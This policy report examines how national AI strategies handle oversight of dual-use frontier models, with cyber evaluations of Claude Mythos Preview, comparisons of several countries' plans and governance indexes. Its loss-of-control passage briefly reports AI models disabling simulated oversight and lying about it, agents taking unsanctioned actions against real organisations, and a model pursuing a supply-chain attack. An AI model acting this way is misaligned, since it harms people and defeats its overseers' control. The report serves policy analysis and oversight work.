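# Oversight of dual-use frontier AI models in national AI strategies

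## Dual-use AI models and national AI strategies

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A single general-purpose model can write text, program, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas most earlier software did one job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed limit of model size or training compute, because the boundary shifts with technical progress and with the tools and permissions that people give a model.

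Many capabilities of frontier AI models are dual-use, meaning they can be used for beneficial work or to cause serious harm. A dual-use capability is high-risk if its misuse or failure could cause severe, widespread harm. National AI strategies are government documents that set aims and programmes for AI, usually without the force of law. Many of these strategies plan for investment, skills and adoption but don't make any public authority responsible for finding, testing or restricting high-risk capabilities.

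### Where "dual-use" comes from

Export-control officials used the term "dual-use" before AI policymakers did. *Double-edged tech*, a brief published in about mid-2024 by the Brussels think tank CFG, adopted the definition in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that 42 countries recognise. Under that definition, a dual-use item has both civilian and military purposes. Exporters need a licence to ship such items. Software can fall under these controls, but Wassenaar and the EU's export regulation both exempt software "generally available to the public". The exemption makes sense for a spreadsheet, but its meaning is much less clear for a chatbot that is open to anyone with an account and can write attack code.

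Life scientists use the term "dual-use" more broadly, without requiring a military application. CFG notes that a US regulation on pathogen research applies it to research that might affect public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security. A result that helps vaccine makers would count as dual-use if it might also help somebody make a disease worse.

The term "dual-use" has both senses when applied to AI. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) reports that a model scientists use to discover drugs suggested 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours. Bengio and colleagues describe an early demonstration of this kind, in which researchers trivially modified a tool for making molecules less toxic so that it made them more toxic. A list of molecules is still far from a weapon, since someone has to make and test them. But export licensing handles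 cases like this badly, because the dangerous tool was nearly the same software as the useful one.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, then applied the label to general-purpose models themselves, using the term "dual-use foundation models". On CFG's reading, the order based the label on whether such models might help develop biological weapons, exploit software flaws, deceive the public or copy themselves. The EU AI Act does not use the term for AI models. The wider, life-science sense is more useful for frontier models because criminals are as much of a worry as armies.

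### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. It gave the model to selected defenders instead. Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws.

To break into a computer, an attacker needs a vulnerability, which is a mistake in a program, and an exploit, which is an input that uses the mistake to cause a crash or take control of the machine. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described how they had the model find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security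 vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a mistake might be, ran the program to check, and wrote up anything it found with a demonstration exploit. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain bugs. A final copy reviewed the reports to remove trivial ones.

One result was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but didn't check the start. Its position counter also wraps round when it runs out of digits, like an odometer. An attacker could therefore crash the machine by sending a start value so far off that it registered as both too low and too high, which should be impossible. The thousand runs that produced this and several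 dozen other findings cost under $20,000. The same short explanation of the bug can help a maintainer add the missing check or a vandal take servers offline. OpenBSD's maintainers have since patched it.

Mythos Preview improved more at exploiting bugs than at finding old ones. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Carlini and colleagues graded each crash on a five-step scale, where the top step is complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the top on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening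 and had a working one by morning. The company had not trained the model to do this; the skill came from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's testers were most worried that the model could also join the pieces of an attack into a complete chain.

Those figures come from the company that sells the model, so tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, are particularly important. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover,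 succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no defenders, and the model faced no consequences for actions that would have set off an alarm, so AISI could not say whether it would get into a well-defended system.

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and reached a mixed conclusion. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some people had seen no difference between the two models, partly because some benchmark results came from an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close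 to the maximum on the older tests.

The review could not determine how much better Mythos Preview is at *finding* flaws. Across 21 large organisations, newly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had put up to $100 million of free usage into the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs on that budget. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models recognise several of the showcase vulnerabilities. In curl, a code library that other AI scanners had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, though this is probably due more to how little was left to find than to the model's ability. Still, Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in discovery likely lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

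That gain seems to come partly from the model's ability to write exploits, since a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. So the ability that makes the model most dangerous also saves defenders time. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the company's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

### How strong the evidence is

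Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over AI systems dominate discussion of high-risk capabilities. The kind of evidence differs across these three areas.

The evidence is strong for cyber. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops at December 2025, found it well established that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their operations. In November 2025 one developer reported an intrusion in which the attacker had automated 80 to 90% of the effort. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best models could do apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and expert-level tasks, which usually require ten years' experience, in 2025. These abilities also spread beyond the companies that reach them first. In 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, performed on cyber tasks like closed models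 released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It is still unclear how far AI has raised the total number or severity of attacks, because better detection would also increase the counts.

There is strong evidence that AI models have extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry, but mixed evidence that they help people with the practical work of making a weapon. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. By the end of 2025, models had far surpassed this baseline in biology and were quickly approaching it in chemistry. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. But making a weapon also requires equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. The right way to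 test whether models help with this is an "uplift study", which compares people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. One such study found that models helped substantially on stand-in tasks. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they had small samples and used models that are now out of date.

This uncertainty will be hard to remove, since a realistic trial could break the law or the weapons treaties. Researchers mostly study harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models in 2025 without proof of danger, because they could not rule it out.

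Loss of control is the risk with the least evidence and the most disagreement. Bengio and colleagues use the term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the necessary abilities, though in laboratory tests models had disabled simulated oversight and made false statements about it afterwards. In 2026, incidents also occurred outside the laboratory. During a routine cyber evaluation, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later investigated why Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, had pursued a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack through software on which others depend. Qiao and colleagues cite an OpenAI incident in which a model got around its controls and affected real infrastructure. None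 of these incidents meets the definition of loss of control, but they make it harder to maintain that models exceed their instructions only in contrived experiments.

Specialists disagree on how to rank such dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, includes one comment that dangerous capabilities are low-probability but high-impact, and another that the harm from them is already severe.

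### Strategies, laws, regulators and testing institutes

Readers of government announcements easily confuse strategies, laws, regulators and testing institutes. A strategy states what a government intends, and a company that ignores it has usually broken no rule. A law creates duties, as do the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act, the latter in force since January 2026. A regulator has legal power to enforce such duties, for instance by demanding documents or imposing fines. A testing institute measures what models can do.

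Britain shows why testing AI models should be distinguished from regulating them. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes an institute that tests models and helps companies strengthen their safeguards, while separate regulators act according to context. AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. After observing Anthropic's Mythos Preview take over a simulated company network, it published the result and advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep logs, but it had no power to order Anthropic to do anything.

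### Risk by use and risk by capability

A law also has to define what makes an AI system risky. The EU AI Act, as Qiao and colleagues summarise it, classifies applications by risk level and attaches different obligations to each. A "high-risk system" in the Act is one with a sensitive use, such as hiring or medicine, however powerful the model behind it. There is a good argument for classifying systems by use. A mediocre model can do a lot of harm when it sorts job applicants or hospital patients, and a rule aimed only at the most powerful models would not cover it.

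Classifying AI systems by intended use works poorly for a model like Mythos Preview. The model could write exploits as soon as Anthropic had trained it, although nobody had asked for that ability and nobody had yet built a product on the model or named a purpose for it. A thief who copied the model, or a customer who lied about the purpose, would not declare an intention to attack a hospital network. Rules that apply only after a use has been classified therefore come too late for such a model, and if its developer has released the weights, nobody can take them back. However, EU lawmakers added separate duties for general-purpose models, which have their own legal thresholds and have applied since August 2, 2025.

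Judging models by capability is also difficult because a measured capability depends partly on the test, which makes a low score weak evidence of safety. In AISI's simulated attacks, Mythos Preview kept improving as the testers let it process more text, up to their limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and the testers expected further gains beyond that. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a dangerous ability can stay hidden until after release.

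Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's capability, measured it and decided who could have access, while holding what it called "ongoing discussions" with US officials. Another company might have released the model commercially. A governance gap exists when no public authority has the duty or power to identify a high-risk capability, test it, receive reports of its failures or restrict it. A country can have a strategy, a law and even a testing institute and still have part of that gap. Qiao and colleagues examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. More than half had relatively stable arrangements for laws, policies and ethical rules, but fewer than 30% had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and only about a fifth for mitigating risks and controlling deployment.

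## What national AI strategies say about dangerous capabilities

Five questions are enough to compare strategies on oversight. The first two are whether the government names any high-risk capability, such as writing exploits or designing pathogens, and whether it makes a public body responsible for such capabilities. The other three are whether it provides for testing models before release, reporting incidents, and restricting access to dangerous models.

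The answers in the table below depend on how strictly one reads the strategies. Here, a general reference to "risks" does not count as naming a capability, and funding for safety research does not count as testing before release. "Partly" means that the government plans a voluntary measure, or one that applies to something other than the model itself, such as the chips used to train it.

### The American and British plans

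Oversight measures should be easier to find in the American and British strategies than in most. US companies developed Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Britain's AISI was the first government institute to evaluate frontier models before release, so a lack of expertise wouldn't explain an omission by either government. The two strategies are the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025) and the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). This report's assessment of the British plan is based on its section on regulation, safety and assurance, where oversight measures belong.

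| Question | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk capabilities named? | Yes: cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | No: only "the most significant risks presented by AI" |
| Body responsible? | Yes, for evaluation: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Partly: AISI continues and expands its research |
| Testing before release? | Partly: evaluation in partnership with developers, at no set time | Partly: support for AISI, which already tests some models before release |
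| Incident reporting? | Partly: sharing of threat information, with no duty on developers | No |
| Restricted access? | Partly: controls on chips and synthetic DNA, with model release left to developers | No |

The American plan has thirty headings in three groups, covering innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Only the last two headings, on evaluating frontier models and on biosecurity, deal mainly with high-risk capabilities. The White House warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, and it assigned CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department, to evaluate them with help from agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyber risks. The strategic rationale is that American models are ahead, so a danger found in one of them is probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White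 House’s AI Action Plan*, welcomed this passage on the day of publication, but said the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what the agencies did.

The plan's weak point is its reliance on CAISI evaluating models "in partnership with frontier AI developers". It sets no deadline for the evaluations, no result that counts as a failure and no consequence for a developer who declines. In a passage encouraging open-weight models, the White House wrote that the decision whether and how to release a model "is fundamentally up to the developer". The passage favours open models because startups can adapt them, organisations with sensitive data can run them in-house, academics can experiment on them, and they could become global standards. It makes no exception for models with high-risk capabilities. If CAISI found that a model could help someone make a pathogen, nothing in the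 plan would stop the developer from publishing the weights.

The plan's provisions on incidents are mostly about response. It would set up a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, through which operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI-related threats. The government's playbooks for cyber incidents would cover AI systems, and security chiefs would have to consult officials responsible for AI. These measures would help a power company under attack, but they would not alert the government when a developer discovered a new capability during training or a model got out of a test environment, because developers would not have to report either.

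The plan's firmest measures on access apply to chips, chip-making equipment and synthetic DNA rather than to AI models. The White House called for better enforcement of chip export controls, possibly using features that verify a chip's location, and for new controls on components of chip-making machines. It went further in biology, where every institution with federal research funding would have to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen the requested sequences and verify their customers. The government would enforce this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", whereas the plan's check on models that might design the sequences relies on cooperation.

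There is a good case for screening at the supplier in biology, because it works whichever model the customer used, including a foreign one or one that runs on a private computer. Cyberattacks have no equivalent checkpoint, because someone with an exploit doesn't need to go through a supplier to use it. The plan therefore relies on quick defenders and careful developers to address cyberattacks, the capability with the strongest evidence behind it. The AGORA database of AI laws and policies, in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan*, classifies the plan as applying primarily to government, not to the private sector.

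The technology secretary commissioned Matt Clifford to write the British plan, which the UK government describes as a roadmap for using AI to raise growth and productivity. Clifford recommended that the government "continue to support and grow" AISI's research on evaluations, and he praised the institute as a source of international influence. He also urged the government to clarify quickly how it would regulate frontier models, and said any regulation should preserve the trust and collaboration AISI had built. This condition makes sense because companies had given AISI access voluntarily and might show less to an inspector who could punish them. But it also gives the companies some say over how strict the regulation can be.

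The only new legal power suggested in this section of the plan would loosen regulation. Clifford wanted every regulator to publish an annual account of how it had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth. If that did not push regulators far enough, he suggested that the government consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" and statutory powers to license trial products despite the sector's own rules, but he proposed no equivalent power to block a product.

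The plan cites national security as a reason to have frontier AI companies in Britain. Clifford expected AI to be a dominant factor in national security by 2029 if progress continued at the pace of the previous five years. He argued that the people and countries who decide how these systems operate, including their approach to safety, would have a huge influence on everyone else, and he proposed creating British "national champions". Hosting a developer gives a government more influence than it would have over a foreign company. But someone would still have to test the champion's models, and a government whose industrial policy depended on the company's success would have a conflict of interest in judging them.

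In the British government's favour, the plan dates from January 2025, when no model could yet complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, and the government's response went further than the plan. According to *Government announces new AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, ministers promised to consult in spring 2025 on regulating the most powerful models and to give AISI a statutory footing. However, AISI's work with developers was still voluntary when it tested Mythos Preview in 2026.

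China's main recent strategy leans towards adoption even more. The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, released its "Artificial Intelligence Plus" opinions in August 2025. They aim for over 70% adoption of new AI applications such as agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* mentions safety measures towards the end of its summary, where the opinions call for progress on AI legislation, improvements to the existing systems of security assessment and filing, and a tiered approach to governance. Separate regulations set out what those systems require. Like the White House, the State Council also promotes open-source AI, whose release nobody can reverse.

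### Fifty-six strategies sorted by theme

*How countries write their AI futures*, a May 2026 article in LSE Business Review by Antoine and Chalmers, compares the AI strategies of 56 countries. These are the countries with a flagship strategy in x.Machina, an AI policy database that Antoine and Chalmers co-founded. The article scores the text of each country's most recent strategy on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring does not rely on keywords, so two strategies can get similar scores even if they use different vocabulary.

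The study combined these scores into two measures. "Governance orientation" is the balance of language about ethics and regulation against language about growth and innovation. "Functional emphasis" is the weight a strategy gives to delivering things such as growth, innovation, public services and data infrastructure. Grouping the strategies by their full profiles produced four clusters.

| Cluster | Some of its members |
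|---|---|
| Balanced (Ethics + Regulation), the largest | Canada, France, Germany, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) | Australia, Bangladesh, Brazil, Britain, Denmark, Ethiopia, Italy, Sweden, United States |
| Balanced (Economic + Public) | Argentina, China, Estonia, Greece, India, Japan, Peru, Singapore |
| Low-salience (Ethics + Regulation) | Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

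Antoine and Chalmers found that national AI strategies do not support dividing the world into an American, a European and a Chinese model of AI policy. EU members are spread over several clusters, and China shares one with India and Japan. One therefore cannot assume that a European strategy covers dangerous capabilities just because Europe has a reputation for regulating.

The study reveals very little about safety itself, though, because none of its eight themes is safety or security. If a government added a chapter on AI-designed pathogens, the scores would reflect it only as far as it resembled ethics or regulation. The American and British plans, for example, are in the same cluster, but the American plan names weapons and cyberattacks and puts an agency in charge of evaluating them, while the British section on safety names neither. Singapore is in a cluster without a strong lean towards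 ethics and regulation, but Clingendael's *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), a Dutch study of four countries that lead in particular areas of AI, describes Singapore's approach as strong on safety, standards and guidelines, with support for testing models.

The scoring method adds to the problem. Governance orientation is a balance, so a government that keeps every word about regulation and adds twenty pages on growth will move towards the growth end. Scores also depend on which document is chosen. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 Action Plan for the United States, but note that the thinner legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put the country elsewhere on the map. Machine scoring can also be too generous. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map*, a separate project that used language models to classify about 1,000 mostly American documents, reports that the models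 tended to mark a topic as covered whenever a document contained governance-related language. If the x.Machina scores have a similar bias, vague paragraphs about responsible AI would count for more than they should.

The 56-strategy study is good evidence of what governments emphasise, but it doesn't show whether each strategy covers dangerous capabilities. Finding that out would require answering the five questions for each strategy.

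### When the strategy and the law disagree

National AI strategies can reveal only part of the governance gap, because a government can put oversight in a law and never mention it in its strategy. For example, EU duties for general-purpose models apply in France whatever the French strategy contains. Clingendael notes that France has no central structure for AI governance and has spread the work over existing bodies, so a reader looking for a single responsible authority could easily conclude that no one is responsible. China regulates generative AI services, the labelling of generated content and AI agents through separate rules, while AI Plus is mainly a programme for adoption.

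Most binding AI rules in the United States are in state law rather than the federal strategy. According to *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026), a survey by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, the Trump administration rolled back most of the Biden-era safety rules while individual states took over as the main regulators. The White House plan is partly a reaction to those state laws. Under the plan, federal agencies are to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funding, and to limit that funding where the rules might make it less effective. The plan also commits the federal government to not interfering with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation".

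A strategy can name a danger and praise a testing institute while no authority has the power to act on a bad result. This is worrying because it looks like oversight. The American plan comes close to this situation because CAISI has a clear task, but the plan gives it no enforcement power. Some countries have also passed acts that promote AI but impose no obligations on anyone, and a simple count of countries with an "AI law" would include them.

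### Twenty-four countries sorted by arrangement

The World Internet Conference assessment of November 2026, by Qiao and colleagues, avoids this difficulty by looking at what countries have set up. It covers 24 countries and six dimensions: institutions, technical safety, verification, monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation. The dimensions are divided into 22 indicators, based on 130 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a law requires anyone to report AI incidents. The assessment checks each fact against public evidence, mainly laws, official announcements and membership lists. To count, laws and institutions had to exist on August 31, 2026, and records of action, such as enforcement decisions, had to date from 2024 or later.

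Each country then gets one of five tiers on each indicator (S, A, B, C or D, from highest to lowest). A country receives the highest tier whose fixed conditions it meets. A national AI strategy and a code of ethics are together enough for only a C for laws and policies. A country with an AI safety institute but no coordinating body or regulator also gets a C for institutions. Qiao and colleagues describe arrangements as "relatively stable" when they reach S or A, and their headline percentages are the shares of countries in those two tiers.

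| Arrangement | Share of countries at S or A | Least that earns an A |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | About two-thirds | National AI standards, full participation in the international AI standards committee, and one supporting measure, such as a work plan |
| Red teaming and evaluation | Under 40% | Published results of attacks on a model and of tests on a whole system; or system tests with official guidance and a procedure for assessment before deployment |
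| Incident reporting | About a quarter | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record of an incident received or handled |
| Deployment controls | About a fifth | A way to suspend or withdraw a system, a record of an authority imposing such a measure, and either approval rules or required safeguards with published test records |

A fifth of 24 is about five countries, and a quarter is six. The order of the list is what one would expect from the strategies, in which governments are keener on standards than on stopping a release. But the grading partly explains the gaps between the rows. A country can get an A for standards by adopting international ones word for word, joining a committee and publishing a plan, while an A for deployment controls requires an authority that has intervened. A country with a strong regulator and well-behaved companies can't get above a B if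 the regulator has never had to suspend anything. Likewise, a country with a new reporting law can get no more than a B until the government publishes a case.

Other coding rules inflate the figures as a measure of control over high-risk capabilities. Decisions by data-protection, consumer and competition authorities count as action on AI products. A government could therefore meet the hardest condition for deployment controls by suspending a chatbot that mishandled personal data, even if no one had the power to stop the release of a model that writes exploits. Approval rules may also earn credit when they cover systems classed as "high-risk" based on their use rather than their capabilities.

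The "under 40%" figure for red teaming, where testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, measures how many countries have testing expertise. It needs even more care because the evidence can come from any domestic institution, and the sources include the safety documents that companies publish with their models. A country can get an A without any public testers if its private developers test their own products thoroughly. Probably fewer countries have governments with a duty to test frontier models.

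Incident reporting is the indicator closest to the checklist question, because an A requires both a legal duty and some proof that the channel works. The neighbouring results suggest that the weakness does not come only from strict grading. Many governments seem to have assigned responsibility for monitoring risks without deciding how to respond to an incident. About two-thirds of the countries have stable arrangements for monitoring risks, but only around 40% have them for responding to an incident and learning from it, and fewer than 30% for exchanging risk information and holding exercises with other countries.

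The sample probably overstates how prepared countries are worldwide. Qiao and colleagues chose countries partly for the availability of public information, and 13 of the 24 are high-income. The high-income countries did better overall than the eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). Three countries are too few to support any conclusion about poorer states, and the researchers warn against extending the findings to countries outside the sample. The coding can also make a government with a poor website look less prepared than it is, because a "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence.

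The assessment comes from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. Two of its three leaders are at Beijing institutions and the third is at Cambridge. The writing group comes from Chinese universities, a Beijing safety institute and the conference's own staff. Contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and the model developer MiniMax, some of which would be bound by oversight rules, as well as the British Standards Institution, the safety organisation SaferAI and Smart Africa. If the authorship affected the results, it more likely did so through the choice of indicators than through the coding. For example, requiring developers to file their systems with the government counts as a deployment control, and China already has such a requirement. Qiao and colleagues limit any such effect by publishing the conditions for every tier, so that others can repeat the exercise,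 and by giving no country an overall score or rank.

They also leave out military AI, which they call an important part of the subject but outside their focus. This is a serious omission for dual-use models because it excludes the armed forces as possible misusers. It may also hide some of the testing, since defence and intelligence agencies seldom publish what they learn. Under the American plan, CAISI builds its national security evaluations with such agencies, and an assessment based on public sources would miss most of that work. A few governments may therefore know more about dangerous capabilities than the percentages suggest, although knowing about a capability does not give them the power to restrict it.

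## Why many strategies leave oversight out

Governments seldom explain why they leave a topic out of a strategy, so most accounts of the missing oversight are inferences from who wrote the document, when they wrote it and what the government did next. The table lists seven common explanations and the evidence one would expect if each were the main cause.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
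|---|---|
| Economic ministries write strategies as industrial policy | Plans name dangers when security officials help write them |
| The country hosts no frontier developer | Host countries regulate more than others |
| Officials inherited a template that classes risk by use | Reviews cover medicine, hiring and banking, but not abilities that cut across them |
| Security agencies handle the matter in secret | Public plans pass dangers to those agencies without detail |
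| The state lacks evaluators and facilities | Rules follow once a testing institute exists |
| Ministers fear losing a race or investment | Countries with the most AI business to lose regulate least |
| The strategy predates the capabilities | Later documents cover them, and governments revise older ones |

Several of these causes can apply in the same country, so one contrary case doesn't refute any of them, though it does show that the cause in question isn't enough by itself.

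### What Australian ministers and officials put on record

Australia is a useful first case because its officials have had to release briefings and drafting emails under freedom-of-information law. Its National AI Plan came out in December 2025. Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and innovation, launched it in his *Ministerial Address to the Lowy Institute*, where he said he approached AI adoption in the same way as industrial challenges. Much of the speech was about the decline of Australian manufacturing, which Ayres had watched for twenty-five years as a union official. The speech is direct evidence that the government saw its AI strategy as industrial policy.

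Ayres also explained why the plan didn't include a single AI act. Privacy, consumer, workplace and intellectual property laws already apply to AI, he said, and a catch-all law might duplicate them and make regulators less accountable. He thought the technology was changing too quickly for a "set and forget" approach. A new AI Safety Institute would advise regulators on whether laws needed strengthening. None of these reasons is specific to dangerous capabilities.

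The worry about investment is also on record, but it comes from an adviser to the government on economic policy, the Productivity Commission (2025). *Harnessing data and digital technology* warned that getting regulation wrong "could stifle AI investment without improving outcomes". Its main example was the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. One study it cites found a 24% fall in technology venture investment relative to the United States, and another found that the law halved the number of new apps entering the market. The comparison probably overstates the economic harm, because the GDPR applies to almost any business that handles personal data, whereas rules for frontier models would bind a few very large companies.

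Earlier in 2025 the commission had called for a pause on the government's proposal for mandatory guardrails in high-risk settings, and the plan then appeared without them. This sequence suggests that the commission influenced ministers but doesn't prove it.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released several drafting emails from November 2025, but the released text gives no reason for dropping the guardrails. In the emails, ministers' offices returned edited drafts of the plan. One email contained a request for more on how AI affects workers, and later edits reworked a passage about unions, which shows that the offices cared about the plan's effects on workplaces. Officials withheld most of the rest.

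### How the explanations fare in other countries

Fear of losing a race fits the American case much better than a lack of developers to oversee. If that lack were the reason governments left oversight out, the United States should have the strictest rules, but the White House's 2025 plan left the release of models to developers. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, which covers American policy up to early 2025, describes a common belief that American success depends on leaving the country's technology companies free to innovate. Even a bipartisan Senate roadmap from 2024 focused more on foreign competitors than on regulation at home.

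The lack of a domestic frontier AI developer is a bigger factor for countries such as India. Amit Kapoor and Sheen Zutshi of India's Institute for Competitiveness write that India has no binding AI act and is not yet building sovereign AI as China and the United States are. They consider its response to Anthropic's Mythos adequate within those limits, but question whether it is enough to protect Indian systems. A government without a domestic developer may feel powerless, but it still has reason to worry because attackers can use foreign models against its country.

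South Korea is a difficult case for the race explanation because it faces competitive pressure and legislated anyway. It has its own AI companies to protect and wants to catch up with the leaders, yet its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. The Act combines support for the industry with duties on developers, and the Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers it, also promotes the industry. The EU adopted its AI Act in the same year, despite its own worries about investment.

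South Korea also shows that an economic or science ministry can run a law that imposes obligations. Authorship seems to have more effect on what a strategy mentions. The president's national security adviser co-signed the American plan, which names cyberattacks and several kinds of weapons. The British plan was written to raise growth, and its safety section names no dangerous capability. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, the Cabinet Office's October 2026 announcement of new protections, came jointly from several bodies, including AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. Two countries are weak evidence of a pattern, though, and the American officials who named the dangers still chose not to restrict releases.

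Britain is the clearest evidence that expertise alone doesn't produce rules. It had evaluators before almost anyone else, and its ministers understood the danger. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* recounts that Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies building frontier models, and that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, warned that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". A year into the Labour government, there was still no bill.

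The reasons for the UK's delay in regulating AI are less clear. In early 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned governments against deterring innovators, and City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* connects the delay with American policy. A UK government spokesperson said only that regulation remained a priority and that a consultation would follow "in due course". American pressure is therefore a plausible but undocumented cause. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, instead reports that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

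A shortage of evaluators constrained oversight in Australia. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of ministerial briefings, the institute received A$29.8 million over four years. It expected to test frontier models itself by April 30, 2026, but first had to recruit specialists and buy secure computers. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview three weeks before that date. But a shortage of evaluators can also result from leaving oversight out of a strategy, since a government that doesn't plan to test models has no reason to hire testers. More staff also wouldn't give the institute legal authority, as the same briefings describe it as a branch of the industry department that "has no statutory powers" and is not an enforcement body.

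The Productivity Commission's advice is a clear example of classing risk by use. It recommended AI-specific rules only as a last resort and only for particular "use cases", and it told officials looking for gaps in the law to consider the added risk in each one. The commission recognised larger dangers, listing biological and chemical attacks among the possible malicious uses of AI. But an official following its method would look at AI in banking, then AI in hospitals, and might never ask who is responsible for a model that could be used to attack both. The Atlantic Council found a similar focus in the United States, where regulators mostly look at the outcomes of AI systems and seldom at individual models. The EU began with a classification by use and later added duties for general-purpose models, which shows that lawmakers can change this approach.

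Timing explains part of the omission. The British plan came out 15 months before Mythos Preview and the Australian plan four months before. Britain has since changed course. In October 2026 its AI minister called frontier AI "a question of national security" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*). The government also proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), would give it very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

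However, the EU and South Korea legislated well before models could do what Mythos Preview does, and the United States revoked Executive Order 14110, which set reporting duties for the largest models, while capabilities were rising. Australia was also warned three months before its plan, when The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) reported a survey of 64 experts in AI and governance. Their top concern was that AI would give more people access to dangerous capabilities, such as building biological weapons or carrying out advanced cyberattacks. They estimated a 40–50% chance that within five years this would cause at least moderate harm in Australia, meaning more than nine deaths or more than A$20 million in costs. Depending on the threat, 78–93% of them rated the government's measures inadequate.

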